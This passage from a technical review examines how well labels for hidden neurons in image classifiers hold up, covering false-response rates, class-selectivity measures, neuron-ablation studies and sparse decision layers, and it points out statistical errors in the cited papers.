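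Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, rightly insist on measuring false responses, which much earlier work had ignored, but they misinterpret the rate. Neuron 62, labelled "buffet", exceeded 20% of its maximum for 12.4% of images without a buffet. They conclude that at most about 12.4% of detections above this level are wrong. This confuses the share of non-buffet images that activate the neuron with the share of activating images that show no buffet. If 1% of images show a buffet, at least 93% of such detections are wrong, even if the higher threshold loses none of the buffet images. The 2026 study repeats the mistake.

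### Higher thresholds and pairs of neurons

The error-margin study also tried two ways of reducing false responses: requiring a stronger activation, and requiring several neurons with related labels to be active at once. The table shows some of the results from the 2026 version, in per cent.

| Concept | Neurons that must be active | Target images, above 0 | Other images, above 0 | Other images, above 20% of maximum | Other images, above 40% | Other images, above 60% |
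|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 0 | 89.0 | 72.3 | 39.6 | 12.0 | 2.3 |
| Building | 0 and 63 | 80.2 | 43.4 | 12.3 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Pillow | 3 | 98.2 | 61.3 | 28.2 | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Pillow | 50 | 99.4 | 66.8 | 24.2 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Pillow | 3 and 50 | 97.6 | 46.5 | 9.6 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Skyscraper | 54 | 98.7 | 70.4 | 26.9 | 7.1 | 0.9 |
| Skyscraper | 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 80.6 | 13.1 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.0 |

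Combining neurons helps only slightly for pillows and buildings. If the two pillow neurons made their mistakes independently, both would be active for 61.3% × 66.8% = 41% of the other images. Both are active for 46.5%, so they tend to activate wrongly for the same images. At a prevalence of 5%, the share of activating images that show a pillow rises from 8% with neuron 3 to 10% with the pair. For buildings, the share rises from 6% to 9%. For skyscrapers, it rises from 7% with neuron 54 to 24% with all four neurons, but the four together miss about a fifth of the skyscrapers.

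Raising the threshold removes many more false responses. It must also remove some correct ones, but Dalal and colleagues report the rate for target images only for activations above zero, so the size of this loss is unknown. The gain is probably still large. If half of the pillow images that activate both neurons fell below the 40% threshold, 72% of the remaining activations would still be correct at the same prevalence.

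Paid workers added missing annotations to 1,050 ADE20K images, which were then used to check the false-response rates. For activations above zero, the rates were mostly lower than on the web images. For the pillow pair, the rate fell from 46.5% to 12.5%. At higher thresholds, the rate could be higher on ADE20K. For example, neuron 1 exceeded 40% of its maximum for 9.8% of ADE20K images without a crosswalk, compared with 1.5% of such web images.

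Dalal and colleagues conclude that the false-response rates measured on web images either hold for ADE20K or overstate the rates there. At the 60% threshold, however, 11 of the 23 concepts that they count as confirmed had a higher rate on ADE20K. Their combined test for a decrease at this threshold gave a p-value of 0.058, whereas the 2024 version reported one below 0.05. Anyone who uses a high threshold should therefore measure the false-response rate on the kind of images that the network will process.

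### A second network and dataset

Sen Sarma and colleagues repeated the procedure with InceptionV3 and ten scenes from SUN2012, nine of which were the same as before. They trained and validated the network on 3,157 images, and it reached 92.7% validation accuracy. They confirmed labels for 32 of the 64 neurons, and 29 of these passed the significance test. The three that failed were a "cars" neuron, a "plant" neuron and one of two "field" neurons.

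The 32 neurons have 24 different labels, compared with 20 neurons and 19 different labels for ADE20K. The paper compares 32 with 19, which is a number of neurons against a number of different labels. Six of the 32 neurons had the label "snowy_mountain", which is also one of the ten classes.

This network had a crosswalk neuron too. In the second test, it was active for 95% of crosswalk images and 22.9% of other images. If 5% of all images showed a crosswalk, about 18% of the images that activated this neuron would show one, compared with 14% for the ADE20K neuron. Finding a neuron with similar error rates in a different network suggests that the first one was not a fluke.

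The tests used few images, with only 20 target images per label in the second. For five of the confirmed labels, fewer than 80% of these images activated the neuron, so the labels would have failed if the two groups of images had been swapped. Some labels that passed are also hard to believe. Neuron 60, in a network trained only on scenes, responded to 94% of images found for "brocoli, cheese" and 39% of others. It may have been responding to plates, tables or kitchens. The same group did both studies, and a test by others with different images would be stronger evidence.

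### Which scores can detect a wrong label

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* compares 18 scores for neuron labels and proposes two sanity checks. The Missing Labels Test removes some images from the list of those that match a label, and the Extra Labels Test adds some that don't match. A useful score should get worse in both cases. Many common scores fail, including the difference in mean activation between matching images and others. The AUC, the chance that a random matching image activates the neuron more than a random other image, also fails.

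This matters for Concept Induction because the Mann–Whitney statistic is the AUC multiplied by the number of pairs of one target and one non-target image. For the crosswalk neuron, suppose a label fits only a random half of the 50 crosswalks in the 1,000 images from before. About 91.5% of the remaining target images still activate the neuron. The other half of the crosswalks now count as non-target images, which raises the false-response rate only from 28.9% to 30.5%. Both rates are almost as good as before, although the label is too narrow. But the share of images activating the neuron that match the label falls from 14% to 7%.

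A label that is too broad has the opposite effect. If we add 50 random images without crosswalks to the targets, only about 60% of the targets activate the neuron. We therefore need both the target rate, which drops when a label is too broad, and the share of activating images that match the label, which drops when it is too narrow.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* also warns against judging a label only by highly activating images, because this misses images that fit the label but don't activate the neuron. Mixing highly activating images with random ones is also misleading, because it makes high activations look much more common than they are.

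### Testing labels against decisions

A correct label for a neuron's responses does not help explain a decision if the neuron hardly affects the class scores. In Oikarinen and Weng's experiments, neurons linked by a large weight usually had similar labels, which suggests that labels have some connection with the computation. A more direct test is to change something and see whether the decision changes as one would expect from the labels.

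Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, generated text explanations for the classifications of ResNet18, a small ResNet. For each image, they used layer-wise relevance propagation to choose the ten most influential convolutional neurons, labelled them with MILAN, and had GPT-4 turn the labels and positions into a short text. People read the text and chose up to five neurons from a list of MILAN labels. Switching off the chosen neurons changed the predicted class for 66% of images, compared with 19% and 20% for texts from two methods that do not analyse the classifier's neurons in this way.

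This is good evidence that the chosen neurons mattered, but not much evidence about whether their labels were correct. If someone swapped the labels of the "water" and "clock" neurons everywhere, the text for a lake would mention clocks, the reader would pick the neuron labelled "clock", and the experiment would switch off the same neuron as before, with the same result. This network was also right for only 41.4% of validation images, and its less certain predictions may have been easier to change.

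Another of their experiments depends more on what the labels mean. People covered the parts of each picture that the text gave as reasons, up to half of the picture's area. This changed the prediction for 88% of images, compared with 50% and 60% for the other two methods. But the text also stated where each feature was, so a reader could have covered the right place despite a wrong label. The texts were also longer, which may have led people to cover more.

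Mu and Andreas used labels to make networks misclassify images in predictable ways, by pasting part of one image into another. For a neuron in the layer before the output, the prediction follows from its label and its decision weights. If a neuron labelled "snow" has a much larger weight to "ski resort" than to "street", pasting snow into a street scene should raise the margin of ski resort over street by (w_ski − w_street) times the increase in the neuron's activation. If the neurons' labels were swapped, this prediction would fail, because snow would activate a different neuron from the one whose weights were used. A successful prediction is still not conclusive evidence for the label, since the pasted snow also activates other neurons, which may have caused most of the change in the margin. Recording the activations before and after pasting would show how much of that change came from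 the snow neuron.

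## Whether single neurons detect classes, and whether decisions depend on them

Some of the neuron labels that passed their tests were names of the network's own classes, such as "Bathroom" and "snowy_mountain". A neuron that detected a class would respond to every image of it and to nothing else, so its activation would nearly determine the classification. Researchers have looked for such neurons, and have also removed neurons to see whether the network's decisions depend on them. One result does not imply the other, because a neuron might respond only to butterflies but have decision weights too small to affect the classification, while a neuron that responds to dozens of classes might be essential for several of them.

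The main experiments date from 2014 to 2020 and used AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG and ResNets, so their numbers may not hold for newer designs.

### Four measures of class selectivity

Class selectivity is how much more strongly a neuron responds to one class than to the others. There are several ways to measure it, and they can give very different results.

To measure a neuron's precision, a researcher takes the 60 images that activate it most and calculates the share that belong to the most common class among them. If 50 of them show lamps, precision is 50/60, or 0.83. Zhou, Khosla and others introduced the measure in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2015) and counted neurons above 0.75 as object detectors.

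Class-conditional mean selectivity compares averages:

(μ_A − μ_¬A) / (μ_A + μ_¬A)

Here μ_A is the neuron's average activation over images of class A, and μ_¬A is its average over all other images. A is normally the class with the highest average. Since ReLU activations are never negative, the result lies between 0 and 1. A value of 0.5 means the class average is 3 times the average for other images, and 0.9 means it is 19 times that average.

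Recall at perfect precision is the share of a class's images that activate a neuron more than any image of another class does. It equals 1 only if some activation threshold separates all the class's images from all other images. Psychologists call a neuron with such a threshold a grandmother cell, after the idea of a brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

Informedness describes how well a given threshold separates a class from other images:

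informedness = recall + specificity − 1

Recall is the share of the class's images that activate the neuron above the threshold, and specificity is the share of other images that do not. Informedness is recall plus specificity minus 1, which equals recall minus the false-response rate (the share of other images that activate the neuron above the threshold). Researchers usually report the maximum over all thresholds and classes, which is 1 for a perfect detector.

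Gale and colleagues use invented activations to show that mean selectivity can be misleading. In one example, a neuron is active for only one of a thousand butterfly pictures and for no other images. Its mean selectivity is 1, although it misses 99.9% of the butterflies. In another, a neuron has an activation of 1.1 for every butterfly and 1 for every other image. Its mean selectivity is only 0.05, although a threshold of 1.05 detects butterflies perfectly.

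### AlexNet's butterfly neurons

In 2020, Gale and colleagues applied these measures to AlexNet. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet pictures through the network and kept only the 721,536 it classified correctly, which should, if anything, make the neurons look more selective. They examined 233 channels in conv5, 2,738 neurons in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7.

In fc7, 14 neurons had a precision above 0.9, and 1,487, or two thirds of those examined, had a mean selectivity above 0.9. Yet the best recall at perfect precision was only 0.08, for neuron 255, which favoured Monarch butterflies and had a precision of 0.97. At least one picture of something else activated this neuron more strongly than 92% of the Monarch butterfly pictures did. Gale and colleagues found no grandmother cells in any of the three layers.

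The high mean selectivities in fc7 are weak evidence that neurons detect particular classes. On average, neurons scored 0.848 for their most selective class and 0.831 for the next one. Neuron 0 scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among the 100 images that activated it most was the orangutan, with 14 images. Neuron 31 had the highest mean selectivity of any hidden neuron, 0.94, but no class made up more than 11 of its top 100 images. This is probably because many images leave a neuron's activation at exactly zero. The average over images outside a class is then very low, so a few strong responses are enough to give several classes a high score.

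Neuron 1199 in fc6, another butterfly neuron, shows how far the measures can diverge:

| Measure | Neuron 1199 in fc6 |
|---|---|
| Precision among the top 60 images | 0.98 |
| Mean selectivity | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.82 |
| Share of all Monarch butterflies in the top 60 | 0.05 |

Of the 60 images that activated the neuron most, 59 showed Monarch butterflies, well above the 0.75 standard. But the other 1,182 of the 1,241 Monarch butterflies activated it less, across the whole range down to zero, and 72 did not activate it at all. Looking only at the top images would therefore overstate how reliably the neuron detects Monarch butterflies.

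Gale and colleagues also tested channels that Network Dissection had labelled "bus" in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They used 100,000 ImageNet pictures, 300 of which showed buses. Of the 100 images that most activated the best VGG-16 channel, 53 showed buses. This proportion of 0.53 is below 0.75, but 100 randomly chosen images would include only 0.3 buses on average, so the channel clearly favours them. In a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the channel that overlapped most with buses had none among its top 100 images.

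They conclude that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers, but concede that this depends on how selective a detector has to be. The conclusion also depends on using ImageNet's classes as the list of objects. ImageNet treats more than a hundred dog breeds as separate classes, so a neuron that responded equally to all dogs and to nothing else would score poorly for every breed.

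### Why most activating images are false alarms

Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images that activate neuron 1199 above its best threshold show something other than a Monarch butterfly. As with the crosswalk neuron, this figure depends heavily on how rare the class is, because it is a share of the activating images. Monarch butterflies make up 0.17% of all the images.

The paper's figure of more than 99% false alarms is also slightly too high for its own data. Recall cannot exceed 94.2%, because 72 butterflies have an activation of zero. With an informedness of 0.82, at most 12.2% of the other images, or about 88,000, can then be above the threshold, so false alarms would make up at most 98.7% of the images above it. The neuron with the highest informedness, 0.91, also favoured Monarch butterflies. The same reasoning limits its false alarms to about 98%, but the paper again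 gives more than 99%.

If half of all images showed Monarch butterflies, at least 88% of the images that activated neuron 1199 above its threshold would show them. The neuron therefore provides considerable information about butterflies, but not enough to identify such a rare class by itself.

Several neurons of this quality could identify a butterfly together, so the network can recognise butterflies reliably even if no single neuron does. At the limiting rates of 94.2% and 12.2%, an activation above the threshold is 7.7 times as likely for a butterfly as for another image. Before looking at any neuron, the odds against a butterfly are about 580 to 1. If four such neurons made their errors independently, activations above the threshold in all four would multiply the odds of a butterfly by about 3,500, giving roughly 6 to 1 in favour. Real neurons often make the same mistakes, as the two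 pillow neurons did, so the network would probably need more than four.

### What people saw in synthesised images

Gale and colleagues also asked people to interpret the neurons. For each neuron, they synthesised 100 images that strongly activated it and showed them together in a panel. Five or six people judged whether the images in each panel had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, named it.

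| Layer | Neurons judged | Share of "yes" answers | Neurons for which at least 80% of people said "yes" | Agreed names that matched the class of the most activating image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 256 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% |
| fc6 | 2,048 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% |
| fc8 (output) | 995 | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% |

People consistently found an object for only 3.1% of fc6 neurons, compared with 59.3% of output neurons. When they agreed on the object, its name usually matched the class for output neurons but seldom for hidden ones. For one conv5 channel, people saw dogs and the photograph that activated it most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest mean selectivity was "monitor".

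Each output neuron stands for a known class, yet about 41% of them failed the test, so the synthesised images often fail to show what a neuron stands for. If the images fail equally often for hidden neurons, the true share of object neurons in fc6 would be about 5% instead of 3%, which is still very low. Participants also had to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a neuron for stripes would fail, even though "stripes" could be a good label in an explanation.

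The study did not include fc7. Neurons in fc7 are one layer closer to the output than those in fc6, so they might detect classes better, but the results for fc6 and fc8 are too far apart to provide a useful estimate for fc7.

### How many neurons a class needs

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, measured how many of AlexNet's neurons it takes to recognise a class well. They cut out objects from the photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007, which has 20 object classes. For each class, they trained a linear classifier on the activations of one layer, ranked the neurons by the size of their weights in this classifier, and then trained new classifiers using only the top neuron, the top two, and so on.

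They scored each classifier by average precision, which is high if the classifier ranks images of the class above the rest. The table summarises how many neurons they needed to reach 50% or 90% of the whole layer's score. "Fine-tuned" means they had trained the ImageNet network further on PASCAL objects.

| Layer and training | Classes for which one neuron reached 50% | Median number of neurons for 90% | Range for 90% |
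|---|---|---|---|
| conv5, ImageNet only | 1 of 20 | 40 | 15–100 |
| conv5, fine-tuned | 2 of 20 | 35 | 10–80 |
| fc7, ImageNet only | 7 of 20 | 36 | 8–40 |
| fc7, fine-tuned | 18 of 20 | 7.5 | 2–40 |

Before fine-tuning, most classes needed more than 30 fc7 neurons to reach 90%. After fine-tuning, cars and people needed only two each, while sofas needed 40. Training a layer for a set of classes can therefore concentrate information about them in a few neurons. This is encouraging for explanations of small dense layers trained for a few classes, such as the 64-neuron scene networks, though the numbers may differ there.

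Half of the full score is not much, however. A random ranking of the images already has an average precision equal to the class's share of them, which makes a common class such as "person" look easy. Ranking neurons by weight ignores how active they are, so a better selection method might need fewer neurons. Agrawal and colleagues also trained a new classifier for each group of neurons, so their results measure how well a few neurons can predict a class, not how many the network itself uses.

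Another of their experiments suggests that the information is spread across many neurons. They replaced every positive fc7 activation with 1, which left only the pattern of active neurons, and trained a classifier on whole PASCAL photographs. The mean score fell only from 74.1% to 73.7%, so this pattern contains nearly all the class information that a linear classifier can find in the layer. On average, about 22% of fc7 activations were above zero, or roughly 900 neurons per image.

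### Removing one neuron at a time

A network may not need a neuron that predicts a class well if other neurons carry the same information. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) tested this by setting one neuron or channel at a time to zero and comparing the rise in the network's loss on test images with the neuron's mean selectivity.

They tested a fully connected network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. If these networks relied mainly on class-selective neurons to classify images, removing those neurons should have harmed classification the most.

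Removing more selective neurons did not consistently do more damage. For the MNIST network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective neurons did little damage. For the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this relationship came from the early layers. In the later layers of the CIFAR-10 network and of ResNet-50, selectivity and damage were unrelated.

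Networks that relied heavily on individual neurons also tended to classify new images less accurately. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. When they removed more and more neurons in random order, these networks lost accuracy much sooner than networks trained on correct labels. Among 192 CIFAR-10 networks with different training settings, those that withstood the removal of neurons better tended to have higher test accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.914.

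Morcos and colleagues argue that explaining networks by their most selective neurons may be misleading. Their evidence supports this for class-selective neurons, but they note that they did not measure selectivity for features, such as sinks or spotted fur, which most neuron labels describe. A neuron that detects sinks and responds equally to kitchens and bathrooms is less class-selective than one that responds only to kitchens, but it may be just as useful in an explanation.

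In the CIFAR-10 networks, setting channels to their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero. This may seem surprising, because the average is a more typical value than zero.

### Losses hidden in the average

The loss over a whole test set can hide large effects on particular classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* and looked at each class separately. They used AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on either ImageNet or Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

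One conv5 channel in the AlexNet trained on Places responded to beds. Removing it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15, but accuracy over all scenes fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%. Together, the two losses lower the average over 365 classes by only 0.1 points, and small gains in some other classes offset some of the losses in the average.

Effects like this were common. For more than half of the conv5 channels, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a waterfall channel lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. For each class, Zhou and colleagues also removed several channels, each time choosing the one whose removal lowered accuracy on that class most. Removing five lowered accuracy by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen channels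 had almost no effect.

Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes somewhat exaggerates the damage, since even a random disturbance will hurt some class by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random combinations of channels. The largest loss for any class was smaller than when they removed individual channels, so chance doesn't fully explain the damage.

Removing channels with high class selectivity did less damage to overall accuracy than removing less selective ones, but more damage to the class affected most. Both can be true because a channel that serves only a few classes has little influence on the others. A simple model used a channel's selectivity for each class to predict which class would lose the most accuracy when that channel was removed. It was right for 38% of channels in two networks it was not trained on, which is much better than guessing among 365 classes.

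These results are good evidence that decisions about particular classes depend on individual channels, but the AlexNet results are for convolutional layers. The effects may well be smaller in fc7, because the standard AlexNet and VGG use dropout on fc6 and fc7, and dropout spreads the information about a class over many channels. When Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with dropout on conv5, removing single channels from that layer did much less damage to the worst-affected class.

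### Deleting neurons in fc6 and fc7

In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) removed neurons one at a time from two fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7, of AlexNet and VGG-19. They tested all 4,096 neurons in each layer this way, using 5,000 ImageNet pictures, five for each class.

| Network and layer | Median increase in loss when one neuron is removed | Rank correlation between selectivity and the increase |
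|---|---|---|
| AlexNet fc6 | 0.053% | −0.43 |
| AlexNet fc7 | 0.064% | −0.09 |
| VGG-19 fc6 | 0.023% | −0.32 |
| VGG-19 fc7 | 0.030% | −0.10 |

Removing a typical fc7 neuron raised the loss by well under a tenth of a percent. In fc6, removing less selective neurons did more damage. This relationship almost disappeared in fc7, which agrees with what Morcos and colleagues found in later layers. In the layer before the output, a neuron's class selectivity therefore barely predicts how much the network as a whole depends on it.

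The improved performance in the study's title applies only to some neurons. Among the more selective half of AlexNet's fc6 neurons, removing 597 lowered the total loss. Kanda and colleagues found that removing one of these neurons typically raised the loss for the class that activated it most and lowered the loss for the other classes. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in convolutional layers. Kanda and colleagues also found it in VGG-19's fc6, but did not make the comparison for fc7.

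They also kept only 1,000 neurons in a layer and varied the mixture of more and less selective ones. In both fc6 and fc7, mixtures did better than either kind alone. So the selective neurons were useful, even though removing any single one had little effect.

The choice of pictures probably makes all these effects look smaller than they would in ordinary use. Kanda and colleagues used the five pictures of each class that the networks handled best. The correct class usually leads by a wide margin on such pictures, so losing one neuron is unlikely to change the answer. Pictures with two close classes would be a harder test. Five pictures are also few for measuring selectivity, because one unusually strong response can make a neuron look selective for a class.

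### Training networks for or against selectivity

Removal experiments have a limitation that more careful testing cannot fix. They show what happens when a trained network loses a neuron that it had learned to use, but not whether it needed selective neurons in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training itself. They minimised

loss = cross-entropy − α × average class selectivity

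where the average covers the channels of the convolutional layers. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

For ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, ordinary training gave an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. Reducing selectivity to 0.12 gave about the same accuracy as ordinary training, and accuracy declined once selectivity fell below about 0.10. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting, and at α = 5 accuracy was about 25%.

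On CIFAR-10, lowering selectivity reduced accuracy only slightly. ResNet20 lost about 2 percentage points when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20, and a version of VGG16 lost about 1 point when its selectivity fell by a factor of 10. The VGG16 network had a dense layer of 512 neurons before the output, but the penalty applied only to the convolutional layers, so the dense layer could still develop selective neurons.

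Leavitt and Morcos conclude that networks can classify images well without class-selective neurons, which is convincing for the network as a whole but less so near the output. When they penalised selectivity only in the last three layers, ResNet18's accuracy rose by less than half a point at best, and a slightly stronger penalty removed the gain. ResNet20's accuracy fell. Rewarding selectivity in these layers also lowered accuracy in both networks, which surprised Leavitt and Morcos because the output layer has to be selective.

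They also checked whether class selectivity had only shifted from individual channels to combinations of channels. In each layer, they searched for the weighted combinations with the highest class selectivity. Over the whole network, even these became less selective as the penalty increased. In the last two convolutional layers, however, their selectivity stayed about the same at every penalty strength, so some class information there may have moved from individual channels into combinations.

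### Which results apply to the layer before the output

The four studies differ in how close they come to the neurons that feed the class scores.

| Study | Networks | Layers tested | Evidence about the layer before the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues, 2018 | MNIST network, CIFAR-10 network, ResNet-50 | layers throughout each network | selectivity did not predict damage in later layers |
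| Zhou and colleagues, 2018 | AlexNet, ResNet18 | convolutional layers, including the last stage of ResNet18 | individual channels affected particular classes in ResNet18; fc7 not reported |
| Kanda and colleagues, 2020 | AlexNet, VGG-19 | fc6, fc7 and convolutional layers | removing one fc7 neuron had little overall effect; effects on its own class not reported |
| Leavitt and Morcos, 2020 | ResNet18, ResNet20, a version of VGG16 | convolutional layers, or only the first or last three layers | reducing selectivity helped little or did harm in the last three layers |

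The result for the last stage of ResNet18 applies most directly here, because averaging that stage's final channels produces the neurons before the output. For fc7, the evidence supports a small effect on overall loss but doesn't show how much a single neuron matters for the class it responds to most.

There is also a mathematical reason why selectivity cannot disappear from the layer before the output. Let μ_ic be neuron i's average activation over images of class c. The average margin of class c over class k, taken over images of c, is

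(b_c − b_k) + Σ_i (w_ci − w_ki) μ_ic

Over images of k, the formula is the same with μ_ik in place of μ_ic. If the network classifies all these images correctly, the average margin must be positive for images of c and negative for images of k. Subtracting the second from the first gives

Σ_i (w_ci − w_ki) (μ_ic − μ_ik) > 0

If every neuron had the same average activation for both classes, this sum would be zero, and the network could not classify every image correctly. This restriction does not apply to earlier layers, because the nonlinear layers after them can use patterns that do not show up in the averages. This may be why penalising selectivity was less successful near the output.

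But the differences can be tiny for each neuron. Suppose 512 neurons separate zebras from horses. Half of them have an average activation of 1.05 for zebras and 0.95 for horses, and the other half the reverse. Each neuron's weight to the class that activates it more is 0.1 higher than its weight to the other class, and the biases are equal. The average margin of zebra over horse is then +2.56 for zebra pictures and −2.56 for horse pictures. Yet each neuron has a mean selectivity of 0.05 between the two classes, and removing one shifts the margin by only about 0.1.

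Class selectivity also leaves out the neuron's decision weights and how close the rival classes are, which determine whether removing the neuron changes the answer. Both are available in the layer before the output, where removing a neuron changes each margin by exactly the neuron's contribution to it. A researcher can therefore measure a neuron's importance for a class by counting the pictures of that class for which some rival would overtake that class, without running the network again.

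## Explaining a class with a small set of neurons

A researcher can calculate how much any neuron in the layer before the output matters for a class. But in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, this layer has 2,048 neurons, each with its own weight to every class, and an explanation that lists them all is too long to be practical to read. One solution is to list only the most important neurons. Another is to change the network so that each class depends on only a few.

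### How much a top-ten list leaves out

Wong and colleagues tested short lists of neurons on a ResNet-50. When they kept only the ten neurons with the largest decision weights for each class, whether positive or negative, accuracy fell from 74.0% to 58.5%. When they instead removed these ten and kept the other 2,038, accuracy was 55.2%. A top-ten list therefore leaves out neurons that together can classify more than half of the images correctly.

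The drop to 58.5% may have causes besides missing information. Removing most neurons lowers the logits of some classes more than others, and the remaining weights are not adjusted to compensate. Ranking neurons by weight also ignores how active each one is, so ranking them by contribution might work better.

When there are few classes, a short list of neurons can look like a more complete explanation than it is. A ResNet-50 that classified ten kinds of scene had an accuracy of 83.3% with all its neurons, 83.6% with only the top ten for each class, and 81.2% with those removed. The top neurons were enough to classify the scenes, but the network did almost as well without them.

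### Refitting the decision layer

Wong and colleagues' remedy is to keep the neurons as they are and fit a new decision layer in which most weights are exactly zero. They use a statistical method called the elastic net. For classification, it chooses the weights and biases that minimise

(1/N) Σ_n −log p(y_n) + λ Σ_c Σ_i [ α |w_ci| + ((1 − α)/2) w_ci² ]

The first term is the average cross-entropy over N training images, where p(y_n) is the probability of the correct class for image n. It keeps the layer accurate. The second term penalises large weights. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α, between 0 and 1, divides the penalty between the absolute values of the weights and their squares.

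The penalty on the sizes of the weights makes some of them exactly zero. A weight stays at zero unless moving it away from zero would lower the cross-entropy at a rate greater than λα. A penalty on squares alone shrinks weights, as weight decay does, but rarely makes them exactly zero, because its slope is zero when the weight is zero.

The penalty on squares helps when neurons duplicate each other. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation and together need a weight of 0.4. The sizes of their weights add up to 0.4 however the two neurons divide it. The squares of their weights add up to 0.16 if one neuron has all of it, but only 0.08 if each has half. The penalty on squares therefore favours keeping both neurons. Without it, the choice of which one to include in the explanation would be arbitrary.

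Before fitting, Wong and colleagues rescale each neuron's activations to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Otherwise, a neuron with small activations would need a large weight and incur a larger penalty. Rescaling also makes the new weights comparable across neurons. A neuron's weight times its rescaled activation is its contribution to the logit, relative to its contribution at its average activation.

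Repeating the fit with different values of λ gives a series of layers, from one with no nonzero weights to a dense one. Wong and colleagues picked the sparsest layer whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. On ImageNet, 20 to 30 neurons per class were enough, so the layer had 20,000 to 30,000 nonzero weights instead of two million. The table shows the results for an ordinary ResNet-50 and for one with adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to mislead the network.

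| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | All neurons | Top ten per class | All except the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original layer | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Ordinary training, refitted layer | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Adversarial training, original layer | 61.2% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| Adversarial training, refitted layer | 60.0% | 45.8% | 19.8% |

For the ordinary network, refitting lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, and the top ten neurons now account for nearly all of the remaining accuracy. The rise from 58.5% to 69.8% is better evidence than the fall from 55.2% to 10.8% in the last column, because both figures in the rise are for the top ten neurons. In the last column, "all except the top ten" means 2,038 neurons per class in the original layer but only about 10 to 20 in the refitted layer.

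A sparse layer also makes a neuron's contribution to a single class easier to interpret. Adding the same number to all of a neuron's class weights would leave the probabilities unchanged, but it would turn many zeros into nonzero weights and so increase the penalty. With 20 to 30 neurons per class, the average neuron has nonzero weights to only 10 to 15 of the 1,000 classes. Its contribution to a class therefore shows its effect relative to a typical class, to which it adds nothing. Close rivals may still share the neuron, so the margin is a better measure for comparing them.

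However, the refitted network is a different classifier, and its short list of contributions adds up to its own margins, not the original network's. Since their accuracies differ by 1.8 points, the two networks must disagree on at least 1.8% of images, and probably on many more. The list is therefore an exact explanation of the refitted network's decisions but only a source of hypotheses about the original network's.

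Tests supported some of these hypotheses. Wong and colleagues edited photographs to include patterns the refitted layer relied on. Adding a chain-link fence changed the layer's prediction to "ballplayer", and adding water changed it to "snorkel". The original layer's prediction also changed, but only in some cases.

### Whether people understand the shorter list

Wong and colleagues tested whether a sparse layer is easier to understand by asking people to predict the network's behaviour. Participants saw five randomly chosen neurons that the layer used for a class, with their feature visualisations and weights, but not the name of the class. They chose which of three photographs matched best. The correct answer was the photograph for which the network gave that class the highest probability, even if the photograph showed something else.

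Participants were right in 63.0% of trials with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense layer, where guessing would give 33.3%. Those with the sparse layer saw much more of what determined the answer, because five neurons are between a sixth and a quarter of the neurons that determine a class in that layer, but a tiny fraction of those in the dense layer. The difference in accuracy does not mean that the sparse layer's neurons were easier to interpret, since both layers use the same 2,048 neurons.

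Short lists also help trace mistakes. For over 30% of the sparse layer's errors on ImageNet, setting one neuron to zero corrected the answer. Wong and colleagues showed people such images with visualisations of two neurons, the most active for the predicted class and the most active for the correct class. People found the first neuron's pattern in 70.7% of the images and considered it the better match in 60.1%. When a random neuron replaced the first, the figures were 16.6% and 10.6%.

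Many of these mistakes therefore have a visible cause. In one example, red tips on an object led the network to output "maracas". However, not every error in the 30% can be blamed on a single neuron, because when two classes have close scores, removing any of several neurons may reverse their order.

### Training a network to use five neurons per class

Twenty neurons are still a lot for one explanation, but refitting works poorly with fewer. Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Q-SENN*, limited Wong and colleagues' method to five neurons per class. Accuracy on ImageNet was 58.0%, compared with 76.1% for the dense ResNet-50 they started from. They recovered most of the loss by training the neurons to suit the sparse layer:

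1. Train the network with an additional loss that discourages neurons supporting the same class from responding to the same part of the image.
2. Select 50 neurons.
3. Fit a sparse decision layer and keep only the largest weights, five times as many as there are classes. Replace each of these weights with +a or −a, where a is their average size.
4. Train the rest of the network further with the decision weights fixed, then return to step 3.

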